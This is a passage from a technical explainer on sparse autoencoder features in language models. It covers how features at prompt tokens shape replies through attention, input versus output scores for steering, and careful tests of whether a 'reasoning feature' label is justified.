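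Goodfire's result may differ from that of He and colleagues because the two experiments tried to change different things. He and colleagues strengthened features that affect whether the model starts to reason, which is determined at the boundary. Their method also worked on a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 36.8% to 74.8%. One of Goodfire's examples was a feature for division, meant to change the operation in a multiplication problem. R1's opening phrase is nearly fixed, so a feature for content may have little to change until that phrase ends.

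For firing statistics, it is safest to give an opening such as R1's "Okay," its own counter, like the template tokens. A feature that fires in prompts and on "Okay," but nowhere else in R1's output is prompt-only if the boundary comes after the opening, but not if it comes before. With three counters, readers can apply either boundary.

### How a feature that is silent in the reply can shape it

While a model writes a reply, its attention layers keep reading information stored at the prompt tokens. A feature that fired on one of those tokens can therefore affect the reply without firing again. Leaving out the normalization that precedes each layer, an attention head adds the following to the residual stream at token $t$:

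$$\sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ pays to it, and $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies and in what form. If feature $i$ fires on token $j$, its part of $x_j$ is $f_i(x_j)\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The head therefore adds

$$\alpha_{t,j}\, f_i(x_j)\, W_{OV}\, d_i$$

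at token $t$. This depends on the feature's activation at the prompt token and not on its activation at token $t$. With an activation of 10 and an attention share of 0.2, the head adds $2\,W_{OV}\,d_i$ to the reply token's vector.

The feature can fail to fire at token $t$ for two reasons. First, the attention layers that read $x_j$ come after the layer where the SAE reads, so the information they copy cannot appear in the vector that the SAE receives at token $t$. Second, the matrix usually turns $d_i$ into a different direction. An SAE at a deeper layer could detect the copied information, but probably as a different feature.

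A feature on a prompt token can also influence where later tokens attend, because attention shares depend on the same vectors. It can also act through the text the model generates. Once a change at the boundary makes the model write "Let" instead of a number, that word alone makes a step-by-step answer more likely, even if no later token attends to the changed prompt vector. The experiment by He and colleagues does not separate these routes. Forcing the unmodified model to begin with "Let" would show how much of the accuracy gain comes from the first word.

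*Many Are My Names* offers more specific evidence that the prompt side matters. Four features at layer 9, when strengthened, make the model step out of a role and comment on the task as an assistant. Three of them also do this mid-conversation, after the persona has already replied, but only if the intervention covers at least part of a later user message. Strengthening the features only while the model writes is not enough, so the effect must depend on how the model processes the prompt.

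A direct test would switch a feature off on prompt tokens only, then measure how the probability of a previously sampled reply changes. The words of the reply stay the same, so any change must come through attention to the prompt or from the activations at the last prompt token. Repeating the test on reply tokens only would show whether the feature matters more in the prompt or in the reply.

If the probability doesn't change, the feature may still have a role. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names*, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. This may be because the SAE had split the information among several features, or because several prompt tokens store the same information and the model can recover it from the others. Switching off a group of related features on all prompt tokens is a better test, though it also damages the activations more.

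### Where a feature fires and what it causes

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures firing and effect with separate scores. Both scores start from a list of the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when multiplied directly by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list, so it is high if the feature fires on the same tokens it promotes.

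The output score measures what happens when the feature is made very active on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". For each version of the model, with and without the intervention, they take the highest-ranked token from the list and compute

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among all possible next tokens, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the value of $P$ with the intervention minus the value without it. For a token near the top of a large vocabulary, $P$ is almost equal to $p$.

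Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reverses in the last third. In the layers between, both scores are low. Few features score highly on both.

For example, a feature at layer 8 fires on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strengthening it a little has no visible effect, and strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature at layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Its input score is zero, which means the tokens it fires on most strongly are not among the hair-related words it promotes. At the right strength, it makes the model write fluent sentences that mention hair.

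Despite their names, input features and output features can both fire in prompts and in replies. Each token the model generates becomes input for the next step, so an input feature such as the "primary" feature can fire in a reply whenever the model has just written that word. An output feature can fire in a prompt because the model predicts the next token there too.

A feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. The "primary" feature clearly does, but the words it brings about are not the ones on its list. The score also covers only a single next-token prediction, so it would miss a feature whose information the model stores in the prompt and uses fifty tokens later. This could explain some of the low scores in the middle layers, where many features may serve as intermediate steps.

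Output scores are still useful for choosing features to strengthen. When features needed an output score of at least 0.9, generated texts contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 words from the feature's list, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without a minimum. This test is biased towards the score because the test and the score use the same list. On AxBench, a separate benchmark for methods that steer a model's output, a minimum score of 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 at both layers.

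A feature's firings can also suggest a different speaker than its effect does. In *Many Are My Names*, one of the features that bring out the assistant fires in every sample that requests a story and is hardly active in the other settings. Strengthening it makes the model describe how a story should be written instead of writing one. Calling it only a story feature, based on its firings, or only an assistant feature, based on its effect, would be misleading.

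Labels based on effects also need controls. *Many Are My Names* strengthened and suppressed each feature by twice its peak activation at every token. This is far outside the normal range. For a feature like 4360, which usually fires at one or two positions, it also changes hundreds of tokens where the feature would not fire. When the study did the same with random directions at layer 9, 72% of them also had effects consistent enough to pass its test. None of the random directions made the model behave like an assistant, so the assistant effects are much stronger evidence than consistency alone.

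The effect of an intervention also depends on its strength. Goodfire found that some features of R1 had the intended effect at moderate strengths, but at higher strengths the model returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. A researcher who tested such a feature only at a single high strength could wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

### Testing the label "reasoning feature"

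A common way to find reasoning features is to look for those that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. The 2026 study *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that many of these features depend on a few tokens. It inserted a few of the tokens associated with each candidate feature into ordinary text without reasoning, and between 45 and 90% of the candidates activated, depending on the set-up.

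For those candidates, firing is not evidence that the model is reasoning, because a word such as "therefore" may be enough to activate them, and reasoning text contains more of these words. The experiment tests what activates the features, not what they cause, so they could still be useful for reasoning. For example, a feature could fire on every "therefore" and still help the model draw a conclusion when the text calls for one.

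He et al. tried to rule out that the Llama feature depended on wording. When they asked the model to restate a problem using "First", "Next" and "Therefore" without calculating anything, the feature was less active than when they asked for just the answer. Other prompts that encouraged careful thought without asking for steps did activate it. This is good evidence that those three words aren't the trigger, but weaker evidence against token triggers in general, because He et al. chose the words in advance, whereas the insertion test used tokens known to be associated with each feature.

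Their measurements also limit what the label can mean. They compared the feature's maximum activation in the first 20 steps of replies to GSM8K problems, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. It averaged 0.10 with the prompt and 0.01 without it, and its correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14. The standard deviation with the prompt was 0.41, four times the mean, which suggests that the feature was inactive or nearly inactive in most of those replies. If so, chain-of-thought prompting must usually work by other means, even though strengthening this feature can produce a similar result.

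The activation was also unrelated to whether the answer was correct. He et al. therefore interpret the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well it reasons.

Suppressing 25 reasoning-related features in Qwen3-4B while it answered chain-of-thought prompts reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1% to 12.1%, although its replies became slightly longer. The features therefore do more than make the model write at length. But removing any 25 strong features might also harm arithmetic, so the result needs a comparison with other features of similar strength. The features were also suppressed in both the prompt and the reply, so the model could have read the problem less well or reasoned about it less well. Suppressing them in the prompt alone and then in the reply alone would distinguish the two.

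For the Llama feature, "begins a step-by-step answer" would be a more accurate label than "reasoning". It fits the change in the first word, the early peak and the weak effect of later interventions, and it doesn't imply anything about the quality of the reasoning that follows.
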